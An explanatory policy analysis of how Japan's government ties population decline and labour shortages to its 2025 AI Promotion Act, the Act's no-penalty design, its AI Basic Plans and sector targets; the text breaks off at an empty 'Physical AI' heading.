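# How Japan's government links population decline to its AI Promotion Act of 2025

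## Japan's shrinking workforce and the idea of Society 5.0

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first law specifically on artificial intelligence (AI), on 28 May 2025. The Act commits the government to promoting the development and use of AI, sets up a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister, and contains no penalties. Japanese officials often link AI policy to population decline, arguing that the country needs machines to do some of the work as its population shrinks each year. Does this decline explain why Japan chose a law that promotes AI without imposing penalties?

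A shortage of workers may lead a country to want more AI, but it does not by itself justify sparing AI companies from fines, because a government can subsidise a technology and punish its misuse at the same time. The official reasons for leaving penalties out of the Act date from an expert report of February 2025. The demographic argument for AI is about nine years older and began in science policy.

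### How fast the population is falling

Japan had 127.04 million residents in October 2016. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *人口推計* (2026), a monthly series of population estimates, puts the number on 1 August 2026 at 122.68 million, about 590,000 fewer than a year earlier. The working-age population, aged 15 to 64, was 73.26 million, or 59.7% of the total. In the year to September 2025 there were about 694,000 births and 1.61 million deaths, and net immigration of 336,000 offset a little over a third of the difference.

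These estimates are probably slightly too high. The bureau's August figures still start from the 2020 census, and the 2025 census counted 122,972,528 people on 1 October 2025, about 246,000 fewer than the bureau had estimated for that day. According to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026), the population shrank by 2.5% between the 2020 and 2025 censuses, after falling 0.7% in the previous five years. Tokyo was the only one of the 47 prefectures to grow. Japan Today's *Japan elderly population hits fresh high at 29.4%* reported that 29.4% of people in Japan were aged 65 or over, and 40.0% in Akita, a north-eastern prefecture.

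The working-age population is for now shrinking more slowly than the total population. It fell by 0.36% in the year to March 2026, compared with 0.49% for the total. Immigration probably accounts for much of the difference, since the number of foreign residents rose by 257,000 that year and 86% of foreign residents are between 15 and 64. More than one in ten people in their late twenties are now foreign nationals.

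This slow decline is officially projected to speed up. The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, a think tank of the welfare ministry, published its current projections in 2023. The central one puts the working-age population at about 62 million by 2040, according to IPP Japan's summary. That would be a loss of roughly 800,000 working-age people a year from now on, three times the present rate. *Japan's population projected to fall to 87m in 2070* (Arab News, 2023) reports that the institute projects a total population of 87 million in 2070, including 45.35 million of working age. The 2040 figure is much more certain because everyone who will be 15 or older in late 2040 has already been born, so only deaths and migration can change it. The 2070 figure also depends on decades of future births.

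### Fewer people and unfilled jobs

A labour shortage, by contrast, means that employers cannot fill their jobs at the pay and conditions they offer. Japan usually measures this by the number of job openings per job seeker. In October 2026 there were 119 openings for every 100 people looking for work, and unemployment was 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026).

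Japan's labour market is tight even though more people are in work than before. Employment reached 69.00 million in October, up 350,000 from a year earlier and the highest since comparable records began in 1953, according to official labour force survey figures reported in 日本時事新聞's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多* (2026). Older people explain much of the increase. Some 9.43 million people aged 65 or over have jobs, about a quarter of their age group, and their number has risen for 22 years running, according to FNNプライムオンライン's *65歳以上の人口29.6％で過去最高* (2026). Younger adults are also more likely to work than they were. The July 2026 edition of the Statistics Bureau of Japan's labour force survey, *労働力調査(基本集計)* (2026), shows 80.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in employment. The number of people neither working nor looking for work was lower than a year earlier for the 53rd month in a row.

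A population can fall while employment rises, and a labour shortage can persist throughout. Population decline reduces the number of customers as well as workers, so a smaller country need not be short of labour. A growing country can still have shortages if its employers expand faster than people apply for jobs. Ageing is harder to absorb than population decline alone, because people go on consuming after they retire and eventually need more care. Better pay, shorter hours or retraining can fill vacancies within a few years, but they would not stop the population from falling.

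The ratio of openings to applicants also varies widely between occupations. In August 2026, when the national ratio was 1.18, there were 8.25 openings per applicant in structural construction work and 3.89 in care, but only 0.29 in general clerical work. These figures come from *人手不足の全体像* (春夏冬, 2026), an overview of the labour shortage by the editor-in-chief of a Japanese news site. *人手不足の全体像* argues that Japan's problem is less an overall lack of workers than a mismatch between the jobs people want and the jobs that are vacant. Working conditions are part of the problem. Labour inspectors found illegal overtime at 54.7% of the transport businesses they visited.

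The mismatch argument is persuasive as a description of 2026 but weaker as a forecast. If the same 80.5% of the working-age population had jobs in 2040, about 50 million people would be employed, some nine million fewer than today. Japan would have to find nearly as many extra workers as it now has workers over 65, or manage with less labour. The argument also raises a problem for AI policy, because software that drafts letters or processes invoices saves labour in an occupation that already has more than three applicants for each opening, and does little directly for building sites or nursing homes.

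### Society 5.0

Since 1996 the Japanese government has set out its research policy in a series of Science and Technology Basic Plans. The fifth, *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2016), introduced the term Society 5.0. The cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016, and it took effect on 1 April (Harayama and Takegami, 2016, *The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary*).

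The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0*, the government's own explanation of the term, numbers societies in historical order: hunting (1.0), agricultural (2.0), industrial (3.0) and information (4.0). In the fifth, digital and physical systems are so closely joined that economic growth and the solution of social problems go together. Connected devices collect data about the physical world, software analyses the data, and the results guide machines and services. Much of this technology already existed in 2016. The planners wanted to add coordination between fields, so that transport data, for example, could also serve energy or health care. They did not expect to connect everything at once and started with eleven priority systems.

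The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), completed five weeks before the cabinet decision, mentions similar government programmes in Germany (Industry 4.0), the United States (the Advanced Manufacturing Partnership) and China (Made in China 2025), all centred on manufacturing. The council wanted Japan to go beyond manufacturing because the country was feeling the effects of low birth rates and ageing. It considered connected systems outside the factory "extremely important" for growth and for a healthy, long-lived society.

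The council raised several concerns about demography in the report. In the introduction, it was concerned that low birth rates and ageing are emptying the countryside. In the first chapter, it listed the same two trends among Japan's most pressing problems, alongside energy, resources, food and poor rural economies, and warned that the rising cost of social security was holding back the economy and living standards. It gave the shrinking workforce less attention in these pages than one might expect, and discussed it mainly as a problem for science, because the number of young people will fall further and many able students already hesitate to start a doctorate.

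The council proposed a technological answer to each problem. In the headings of the third chapter's part on "hyper-aging" and depopulation, it promised advanced medicine to keep people healthy for longer, infrastructure to sustain cities and regions, and ways to extend the life of existing structures. The council looked to Society 5.0 as a whole to make up for the shortage of workers. It imagined people living alongside robots and AI, which would tailor services to each user, and it wanted the new society to close gaps in service between regions and between age groups.

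Demography was not the only motive, though, and Japan would have had reasons to pursue most of this even with a stable population. Much of the report is about international competition and Japan's slipping position in research. According to the introduction to an interview with council member Yuko Harayama in Hitachi Hyoron, the government also wrote Society 5.0 into its basic policy for the economy and public finances in 2016, and then into its growth strategy.

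### The 2016 white paper

The link to the workforce is much plainer in *Challenges in Realizing a Super Smart Society*, the main part of the 2016 white paper from the science ministry (MEXT). "Super smart society" was the plan's other name for the society it wanted to create. The ministry observed that parts of this society were appearing first in the fields where Japan had its worst social problems, such as rural depopulation, the falling working-age population and growing medical spending. It wrote that conventional approaches had difficulty with these problems, so it expected innovation, and information technology in particular, to help.

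In the white paper's introduction, the ministry expected technology to make up for missing workers but did not estimate how much labour it could save or by when. Nor did the ministry specify there which conventional approaches it had in mind. If they included employing more older people and admitting more foreign workers, the ministry was too pessimistic. The number of older people in work has risen every year since, and the number of foreign residents has almost doubled, from 1.97 million in October 2016 to 3.82 million in March 2026. The employment figures show that Japan enlarged its workforce during a decade of population decline, largely by means that had nothing to do with AI. Technology may have helped as well, but the figures do not show how much.

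The ministry also said that the same technology would have different effects in Japan, whose working-age population was falling, and in the United States, whose population was still growing. It argued that because Japan had faced these problems early, its solutions would be useful to countries that faced them later, and that its super smart society was likely to "serve as an example for the future development of the world". The white paper's subtitle calls Japan a "Global Frontrunner".

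This suggests that a country that ages first could sell its solutions abroad. The ministry's introduction refers to setting an example for others and does not mention exports, but it places the project in a global economic contest, and the plan has a section on innovation that anticipates global needs. The reasoning is plausible up to a point, because an early problem gives companies an early market at home, with customers who cannot easily wait. But the companies that solve the problem may not be Japanese. If Japanese care homes and builders end up buying foreign AI, it could still ease the labour shortage without giving Japan solutions to export.

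In March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a non-binding statement of seven principles that include privacy, security, fair competition and accountability. Its introduction again presents Japan as the first country to face the problems of a mature society, including ageing, labour shortages and rural depopulation, and again presents AI as a way to solve them. The statement added a list of conditions that AI ought to meet while doing so.

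The 6th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 26 March 2021, kept Society 5.0 but changed its emphasis. The Cabinet Office now describes a society that is sustainable, safe, and resilient against threats and unpredictable events, and in which individuals can achieve different kinds of well-being. Digital and physical systems still merge, now through "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems on which planners can test changes first. The plan also includes a role for the humanities and social sciences in addressing the ethical, legal and social questions that new technology raises. Neither the 2016 definition of Society 5.0 nor the 2021 one mentions population, although ageing was a reason for wanting such a society.

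In 2015, the council asked for new rules to protect personal information and for codes of conduct on security. The plan's section on regulation is about revising existing rules to suit new products and business models. None of this yet concerned an AI law or penalties.

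## The official case for a law without penalties

The Japanese government began considering an AI law in July 2024, when it created the AI Policy Study Group under the AI Strategy Council, an expert body that had advised it on AI since 2023. Until then it had governed AI mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines and other norms that no court or regulator can enforce directly. The study group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies. On 4 February 2025 the two groups issued their joint interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, later told the council that the government had submitted its bill in light of that report, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

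### Low use and public unease

The experts began with two problems: few people and companies in Japan were using AI, and much of the public did not trust the existing rules to make it safe. The government gave the same two reasons for the law in the Cabinet Office's official summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. The figures on use come from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, and the figures on attitudes come from a survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG.

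| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% |
| Companies using it at work | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

Japan's 13% was the lowest of the 17 countries. According to the government's summary, private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. The experts warned that Japan could become less competitive if AI use stayed so low.

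In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained its draft of the law to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. Its briefing document, *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), names public unease as a major reason why AI had not spread further in Japan. It cites a 2024 opinion poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about it, while about 70% of those who had not were more anxious. The poll does not show whether the anxiety or the lack of use came first, since people may also become less anxious about AI by using it.

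If anxiety causes low use, as the officials believed, then low use is a poor argument against penalties, because anxious people might use AI more readily if they knew the state would punish its misuse. In another survey cited in the interim report, 66% of 4,000 respondents wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the criminal use and abuse of AI, the most common request. The experts needed further reasons to recommend a law without penalties, and most of these concern how companies respond to regulation.

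### The argument about penalties

The first reason is that Japan already has laws against most of the harm AI can do. The experts listed 14 kinds of risk, from leaked trade secrets to deepfakes, and matched 13 of them with existing laws. The exception was the possibility that people lose control of an AI as capable as a human across many tasks. In real cases the experts cited, prosecutors could treat pornographic videos with celebrities' faces as defamation and copyright infringement, and the penal code covered both a computer virus written with generative AI and a fraud that used an AI-generated woman to obtain money.

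The list is less reassuring than it first appears, because a law can deal with the same subject as a risk without giving anyone a duty to prevent it. The experts matched the risk that someone becomes absorbed in conversations with a chatbot and takes their own life with the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which mainly sets out what public bodies should do. They matched the growing electricity demand of AI development with the law on global warming countermeasures.

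The experts then compared penalties with guidelines. They accepted that penalties make rules effective, because public bodies can use force to back them up. But they thought penalties might hold back the field they regulate. And because penalties affect people's rights, legislators must define exactly what they forbid, which takes time and makes the rules hard to adapt. Guidelines can keep up with technology and do less harm to innovation, but they depend on companies' goodwill.

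The experts treated laws that impose duties without penalties as a middle option between these two. They argued that writing duties into law, even without penalties, disciplines companies in Japan and abroad to some extent. The government chose this option.

The experts also wrote that Japanese companies generally have a reputation for taking legal compliance seriously, so a new regulation could make them hesitate more than necessary to develop or launch new services. Because AI changes so fast, they thought, excessive regulation could damage Japan's competitiveness for years. They concluded that the state should respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with the problem. Any such regulation should be clear about what it allows and forbids, and manageable for start-ups.

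The claim about compliance is plausible, but the experts offered no evidence for it, and it does not fit the rest of their case very well. If companies are careful enough to obey a duty that carries no penalty, such a duty could also make them hesitate. A fine matters most to a company that would otherwise ignore the rules. The claim also does not cover everyone the experts wanted the law to reach. They pointed out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and recommended including those companies so that domestic ones would not be at a disadvantage.

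The argument about timing is stronger. In early 2025 nobody could say confidently which uses of AI a law should forbid, and unclear rules are more likely to deter useful work when they carry penalties. But this is only a reason to delay penalties, and it becomes weaker as the government learns more. The experts wrote that the government should consider changing the law or creating new rules if new risks appeared that existing laws could not handle.

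Some participants wanted more regulation. At a joint meeting on 26 December 2024, a member concerned with consumer protection called for strict legal regulation of fraud, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The public then submitted 4,557 comments on the draft report. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the meeting that approved the final version, record that about three-quarters of the individuals' comments concerned matters such as false information and regulation, while many organisations asked the government to avoid excessive investigations and certification. Officials said their revisions did not change the substance of the report. At the same meeting, one member argued that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term.

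### Where population decline comes in

The experts never mentioned population decline or a general labour shortage in the interim report. They wrote that AI can take over work people have done until now, and they were worried about a shortage of AI specialists. One of their survey charts lists "reduces the need for staff" among the images people have of generative AI. But they did not link any of this to Japan's shrinking workforce.

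The Act does not mention population decline or a labour shortage either, although Article 2 defines AI by its ability to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement. Article 1 gives the Act's aims as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy (official English version, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related*, 2025).

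Ministers did use population decline to argue for AI in front of the same experts. At the December meeting, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, submitted a written statement that Japan needed to adopt digital technology and AI fully to maintain public services as its population declined. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba then said that AI was making new robots and self-driving vehicles possible in regions and factories that were short of workers. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he also asked for a bill that would speed up innovation and deal with risks. Neither man gave the shortage of workers as a reason to leave out penalties. Six weeks later, when the groups approved the report, nobody mentioned population decline, according to the minutes of that meeting.

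The Cabinet Office also cites the labour shortage in its explanation of the draft, under Article 8, which asks citizens to take an interest in AI and cooperate with public policy. It gives the shortage as an example of a social problem that AI can ease, through robots that support care workers and serve customers and through automated farming and fishing. Its general case for a new law rests on competitiveness, low use of AI and national security. After the Act passed, Kiuchi again listed relief from labour shortages among AI's benefits in *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (2025), a presentation dated 30 July. He said AI could partly take over answering enquiries, inspection and monitoring, so that people could do more creative work.

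The study group had also heard from Yamato Transport, a parcel delivery company, in September 2024 about the risks of AI and how the law should respond to them. If Yamato mentioned a shortage of drivers, the experts did not include it in their report.

In these documents, the government used demography to explain why Japan should want AI, but it gave other reasons for leaving out penalties, namely unclear rules, fast-changing technology and cautious companies. Those reasons would be no stronger or weaker in a country with a growing population. South Korea, which has an even lower birth rate than Japan, included fines in the AI law it passed in December 2024. The maximum is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by FPF, a think tank that specialises in privacy and technology law. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to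 €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The bill in parliament

The government submitted the bill on 28 February 2025, less than four weeks after the interim report. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer and member of the study group, wrote in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) that the government justified the bill by citing Japan's slow progress in AI and growing public unease.

The Cabinet Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house, approved the bill on 18 April. Two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai, voted for it with the governing Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito, while the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) and Reiwa voted against. Japan Press Weekly, an English-language weekly close to the JCP, reported the vote in *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). Parliament passed the bill on 28 May.

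The committees of both houses attached supplementary resolutions, which are non-binding statements of how parliament wants the government to apply a law. The lower house committee's *附帯決議* (2025) asks the government to make human dignity a precondition of AI development and to promote research on alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human values and purposes. It also asks the government to consider the benefits of adopting AI as well as minimise the risks, and to teach people how to use it safely. The upper house committee's resolution opens with the same requests.

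The lower house committee was more demanding about deepfake pornography, especially when it uses images of children. It wanted strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and more requests to websites to remove illegal material. It asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results. Even for one of the most serious abuses of AI, the committee looked first to existing laws, as the experts had done. It also called for work towards Japanese generative AI services, because foreign products dominated the market and had problems with Japanese.

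### What the Act requires

The Act has 28 articles, most of which are instructions to the government. Under the principles in Article 3, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive and treat the technology as important to national security. It should also promote everything from basic research to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. The article also calls for transparency and other measures to prevent people from using AI for crime or in ways that leak personal data or infringe copyright.

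Article 7 contains the main duty for companies. It covers any business that develops or provides AI products or services, or intends to use AI in its work. Such a business "is to endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and it "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The duty to cooperate is worded more firmly for companies than for citizens and research institutes, which need only endeavor to cooperate, although FPF describes the companies' duty as a non-binding duty to make an effort. Officials chose the firmer wording because they saw companies as the link between research and society. Still, the Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate.

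Under Article 13, the government must issue guidelines in line with international norms. Officials mainly had in mind the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. Under Article 16, the government must follow developments in AI, analyse cases where its misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It must then use the results to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The experts had wanted a legal basis for such inquiries because the government could not conduct them without companies' cooperation.

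Article 18 requires the cabinet to approve an AI Basic Plan and the prime minister to publish it. A review clause at the end of the Act requires the government to examine how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. Those measures could include penalties, but the clause sets no deadline for the review.

The Act may also lack penalties because of the law it was modelled on. The Cabinet Office says officials drafted each provision with reference to a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which also combines principles, a plan and a headquarters. Such laws, which Japan also has for space and cybersecurity, mainly organise the government's own work. Fining companies under a law of this kind would have required much more detailed duties than "must cooperate".

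### The AI Strategic Headquarters

Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. It drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes the plan's implementation, proposes other important measures and coordinates the ministries' work. The Cabinet Office provides its staff.

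Ishiba had announced the headquarters at the December meeting. The experts wanted one body to oversee the whole field because AI moves quickly from research to use and concerns ministries as different as education and defence. Officials added that the existing councils for science and for digital policy each covered only part of the subject.

The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, opinions and explanations. It can also ask anyone else, including private companies, to cooperate when it finds this particularly necessary. The Act does not let the headquarters fine a company or order it to withdraw a product.

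The articles on the headquarters and the plan took effect on 1 September 2025, and the rest of the Act on 4 June, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act. An expert panel on AI strategy was working by 20 November, when the Cabinet Office presented *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

An employer might use software that scores recorded job interviews and regularly ranks women below equally qualified men. One of the experts raised this kind of problem at the December meeting, saying that the use of AI in hiring was spreading from the United States to Japan although critics had found its results unscientific and sometimes discriminatory. The member was especially critical of software marketed as able to read emotions from faces, which the EU bans from workplaces in principle.

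Under Article 16, the government could collect information about the software, analyse how it had harmed applicants and consider countermeasures. It could advise the supplier to correct the scoring, advise the employer to stop relying on it and warn other employers. Article 7 would require both companies to cooperate, the supplier because it provides an AI product and the employer because it uses one. But if the employer refused to hand over its interview scores, the government could not fine it under the Act or order it to switch off the software.

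The government might be able to name the employer publicly. FPF notes that Japanese media expected it to do this in serious cases, and that the damage to a company's reputation could be a strong deterrent in Japan. The Act does not expressly mention naming companies, so the government would have to rely on its general powers to provide information and take other necessary measures. Naming would probably harm a well-known employer more than a small software supplier abroad.

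Any punishment would have to come from other laws. For bias in hiring, dismissal and staff evaluation, the interim report lists labour laws, the Civil Code, the data protection law and three laws against particular forms of discrimination. The experts added labour laws to their table only after the public consultation. Labour law would treat sex discrimination by software much as it treats discrimination by a human recruiter. An applicant could also sue for damages under the Civil Code, and the data protection authority could act if the employer had misused applicants' personal data. Two of the listed laws, against hate speech and against discrimination towards people of buraku (former outcaste) origin, contain no penalties.

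All this depends on someone discovering the bias, and a rejected applicant cannot compare their own result with hundreds of others. The member who criticised hiring tools cited a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people harmed by an AI decision should receive an explanation and be able to challenge it. The member doubted that Japanese employers followed this principle, and wanted ministries to check whether companies were obeying existing laws, enforce those laws and propose new ones where they found gaps. The Act allows the government to investigate hiring tools in this way, but gives applicants no right to know that software has rejected them.

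## The official case that a shrinking workforce needs AI

The interim report and the Act do not mention population decline, but it was prominent in other government policy at the time. In October 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government set up the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council to use digital technology to maintain public services in a rapidly shrinking society. In its economic policy guidelines of June 2024, the government aimed to keep real growth above 1% a year even after population decline speeds up in the 2030s, and called for labour-saving investment in industries short of staff. Officials wanted to use technology, including AI, to do the same work with fewer people.

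### The first AI Basic Plan

The cabinet of Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In it, the government presented AI as a way to help solve three long-standing problems: population decline, too little investment at home and stagnant wages. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) opens with the same list.

According to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about 15 million, or a fifth, in 30 years. Companies' capital investment in Japan stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen a year throughout, and real wages rose by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States. Officials expected AI agents and robots to ease the labour shortage, data centres to bring in investment, and higher productivity to help real wages grow by about 1% a year.

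Easing the labour shortage partly conflicts with raising wages. A shortage normally pushes wages up because employers compete for staff, and AI that eased it would also reduce that pressure. Wages would then rise only if workers received a share of the extra output from AI.

The government's other motives included selling Japanese AI abroad, reducing the country's deficit in digital services and protecting national security, according to passages of the first plan quoted in a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026. The second plan added "AI sovereignty", the ability to run AI in government, defence and critical infrastructure without relying too heavily on any one country or company.

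### Labour shortages as an advantage

The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026. Its main theme is AI transformation (AX), which means redesigning work and organisations on the assumption that people use AI. The government argued that it can expect AX to solve a great deal "precisely because Japan faces serious challenges such as labor shortages".

This argument makes some sense because an hour of saved work is worth more where staff are scarce, and workers have less reason to resist a machine if nobody is applying for the job it does. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Aging and AI on Japan's Labor Market*, Asao, Seitani and colleagues (2025) found that Japanese industries with fewer workers under 35 tended to invest more in software between 2002 and 2022.

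But companies that need AI are not always able to use it. The government conceded in the same plan that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment up to 2025, which suggests that labour shortages alone are not enough to make companies adopt AI.

Japan's use of generative AI may have started to rise. In the survey for the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 68.9% of Japanese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, up from 49.7% a year earlier but below the shares in the United States, Germany and China. The Cabinet Office also cites a Microsoft estimate that 22.5% of people in Japan used generative AI in early 2026. That rate ranked 48th in the world but was growing the third fastest.

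### Government offices and obstructive laws

The government wants almost all citizens to use AI routinely, and it began with its own staff. About 180,000 government employees can use GENAI, the Digital Agency's generative AI system. According to a March 2026 summary for the agency's advisory board, every ministry and agency was using generative AI by the end of 2025, and 18 of the 25 had introduced it throughout the organisation. In October 2026 the Digital Agency began a trial of software that searches past answers to parliamentary questions and drafts new ones for officials to finalise, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*.

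That trial is mainly a response to civil servants' long hours. Demography matters more in local government, which must keep services running while the population shrinks and infrastructure becomes more expensive to maintain. The interior ministry wants local authorities to use more AI to cope with staff shortages, according to Ziegler's *Japan will mit künstlicher Intelligenz den Personalmangel in Behörden bekämpfen* (2026).

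A week before the second plan, the government adopted guidelines on digital reform that called AX urgent for coping with population decline. It also decided to turn Kishida's council into a new body that would overhaul the laws on developing and using AI, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). The priority areas included medical and elderly care, transport, infrastructure and public administration. On 7 December the new council agreed to review about 16,000 laws and regulations by March and remove obstacles to AI, according to a Kyodo report in Awani's *Jepun tetapkan sasaran penggunaan AI bagi sektor hadapi kekurangan tenaga kerja*. A separate council on regulatory reform is working on rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory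 Reforms to Promote AI*.

Parliament had already relaxed one such law. A 2026 amendment to the data protection law allows organisations to share personal data without people's consent if the data are used only for AI development and similar work that counts as compiling statistics. It also introduces financial penalties for breaking these conditions. The amendment came in the same months that the government was calling AI essential to a country with a shrinking population.

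### Targets for industries short of workers

The council's December decision also set targets for industries with severe labour shortages.

| Industry | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | At least 50% of companies use AI | 2030 |
| Construction | AI saves work equal to that of 25,000 technical and 23,000 administrative staff | 2030 |
| Hospitals | At least 50% use AI | 2031 |
| Health care | Turnover of nurses and other professionals falls by 30% | 2031 |
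| Care services | Average overtime falls by 30% | 2031 |
| Logistics | Drivers spend 17% less time on loading, unloading and similar tasks than in fiscal 2024 | 2030 |
| Public transport | 10,000 autonomous vehicles in operation | Fiscal 2030 |

The targets for workload, overtime and turnover are more informative than a count of companies using AI, because a company could probably qualify as a user by buying a single chatbot subscription. These targets are also modest. The saving in construction equals 48,000 workers, and at the projected rate of decline, Japan's working-age population will shrink by that many people in about three weeks.

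### How fast productivity would have to grow

The working-age population was 73.26 million in August 2026, and the central official projection for 2040 is about 62 million, a fall of 15%. If the same share of people work the same hours, total output will also fall by 15% unless each worker produces more. Keeping output level would require output per worker to grow by 18% (73.26 ÷ 62 = 1.18), or 1.2% a year over the 14.2 years to October 2040.

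How fast output per worker must grow depends on the goal. Keeping output per resident constant would take only 0.6% a year, because the total population is also falling, to about 113 million by 2040 in the same projections. Growing the whole economy by 1% a year, as in the government's 2024 guidelines, would take about 2.2% a year. If as many people over 65 are working in 2040 as now, the growth needed to keep total output constant falls from 1.2% to about 1% a year.

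The government has published two very different estimates of what AI could contribute. The Cabinet Office wrote in its July slides that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI would raise labour productivity by an average of 1.3% a year. It also cited an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies, a Japanese research company, that these technologies would cut working time by 17.2%, equal to about 12 million workers. Either gain would roughly offset the projected decline.

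The second plan's estimate is much lower. In a footnote, the government expects faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Companies usually respond to such gains by investing more, which might bring the effect on growth in output per worker to about 0.3 points. That is a quarter of the 1.2% growth needed to keep total output steady. The rest would have to come from other improvements, which ageing could make harder to achieve. Asao and colleagues found that, across 97 sectors, productivity tended to grow more slowly where a larger share of workers were 55 or older.

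National totals also don't show the mismatch between occupations. In its slides, the Cabinet Office assumes that labour freed by AI will move to occupations that are still short of people.

### Whether AI reaches the right occupations

Asao and colleagues first tested whether ageing causes labour shortages. Using sector-level data from 2008 to 2023, they compared the share of young workers with the share of firms reporting a shortage of full-time staff five years later, allowing for wages, hours and job openings. Sectors with a smaller share of young workers later had more shortages. Most of the estimates are only weakly significant, and the researchers warned that the five-year gap may not fully separate cause from effect. Still, the result supports the government's premise that ageing contributes to the shortage.

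They then sorted Japan's occupations by two measures. Exposure is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities a job requires. Complementarity is the likelihood that AI will help workers rather than replace them. Surgeons and engineers score high on both. Clerks and telemarketers have high exposure but low complementarity, so AI could take over much of their work. Care workers and security guards have low exposure, so AI can do little of their work.

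Japan has a larger share of workers in jobs with low exposure to AI than the other G7 countries, and the paper concluded that this limits AI's ability to relieve the labour shortage. According to the paper, AI has little potential to offset ageing in medical and care work and some potential in construction and transport, mostly in office jobs. People aged 65 or over make up 16.6% of workers in the construction industry, but only about a fifth of these older workers have clerical or sales jobs, while half do the construction work itself.

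To find out whether displaced workers could move to other jobs, the paper measures how much the required skills differ between each pair of occupations. It treats each occupation's skill requirements as a vector and calculates the distance as ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between two vectors. The distance is 0 if two occupations need the same mix of skills and 1 if they need entirely different ones. In terms of daily tasks, clerical work is only 0.09 away from sales, but 0.51 from service work, 0.78 from construction and 0.92 from driving and operating machines. A clerk could therefore switch much more easily to another job that AI threatens than to one that is short of people. Care work counts as service work, so it is closer to clerical work than driving a lorry is.

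Figures on actual use show the same pattern. On 26 October 2026 the Cabinet Office showed its expert panel on AI strategy what share of workers in each industry said their workplace had introduced generative AI: 46.8% in information and communications and 38.5% in finance, but only 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in logistics and transport, and 8.9% in medical and care work. These figures, which include workplaces that were only testing AI or let staff use it if they wished, come from an online survey of 96,156 workers in July 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

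These figures were more than a year old when the panel saw them, and low use does not prove that AI is unsuitable, since hospitals and haulage firms may be slower to buy it. The IMF paper has a similar weakness because it rates whole occupations rather than the tasks within them. AI can write up a nurse's notes even though it cannot lift a patient. The government is counting on this when it proposes AI for medical records and construction paperwork. Nobody would need to change occupation, but the time saved cannot exceed what people now spend on paperwork.

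### Physical AI

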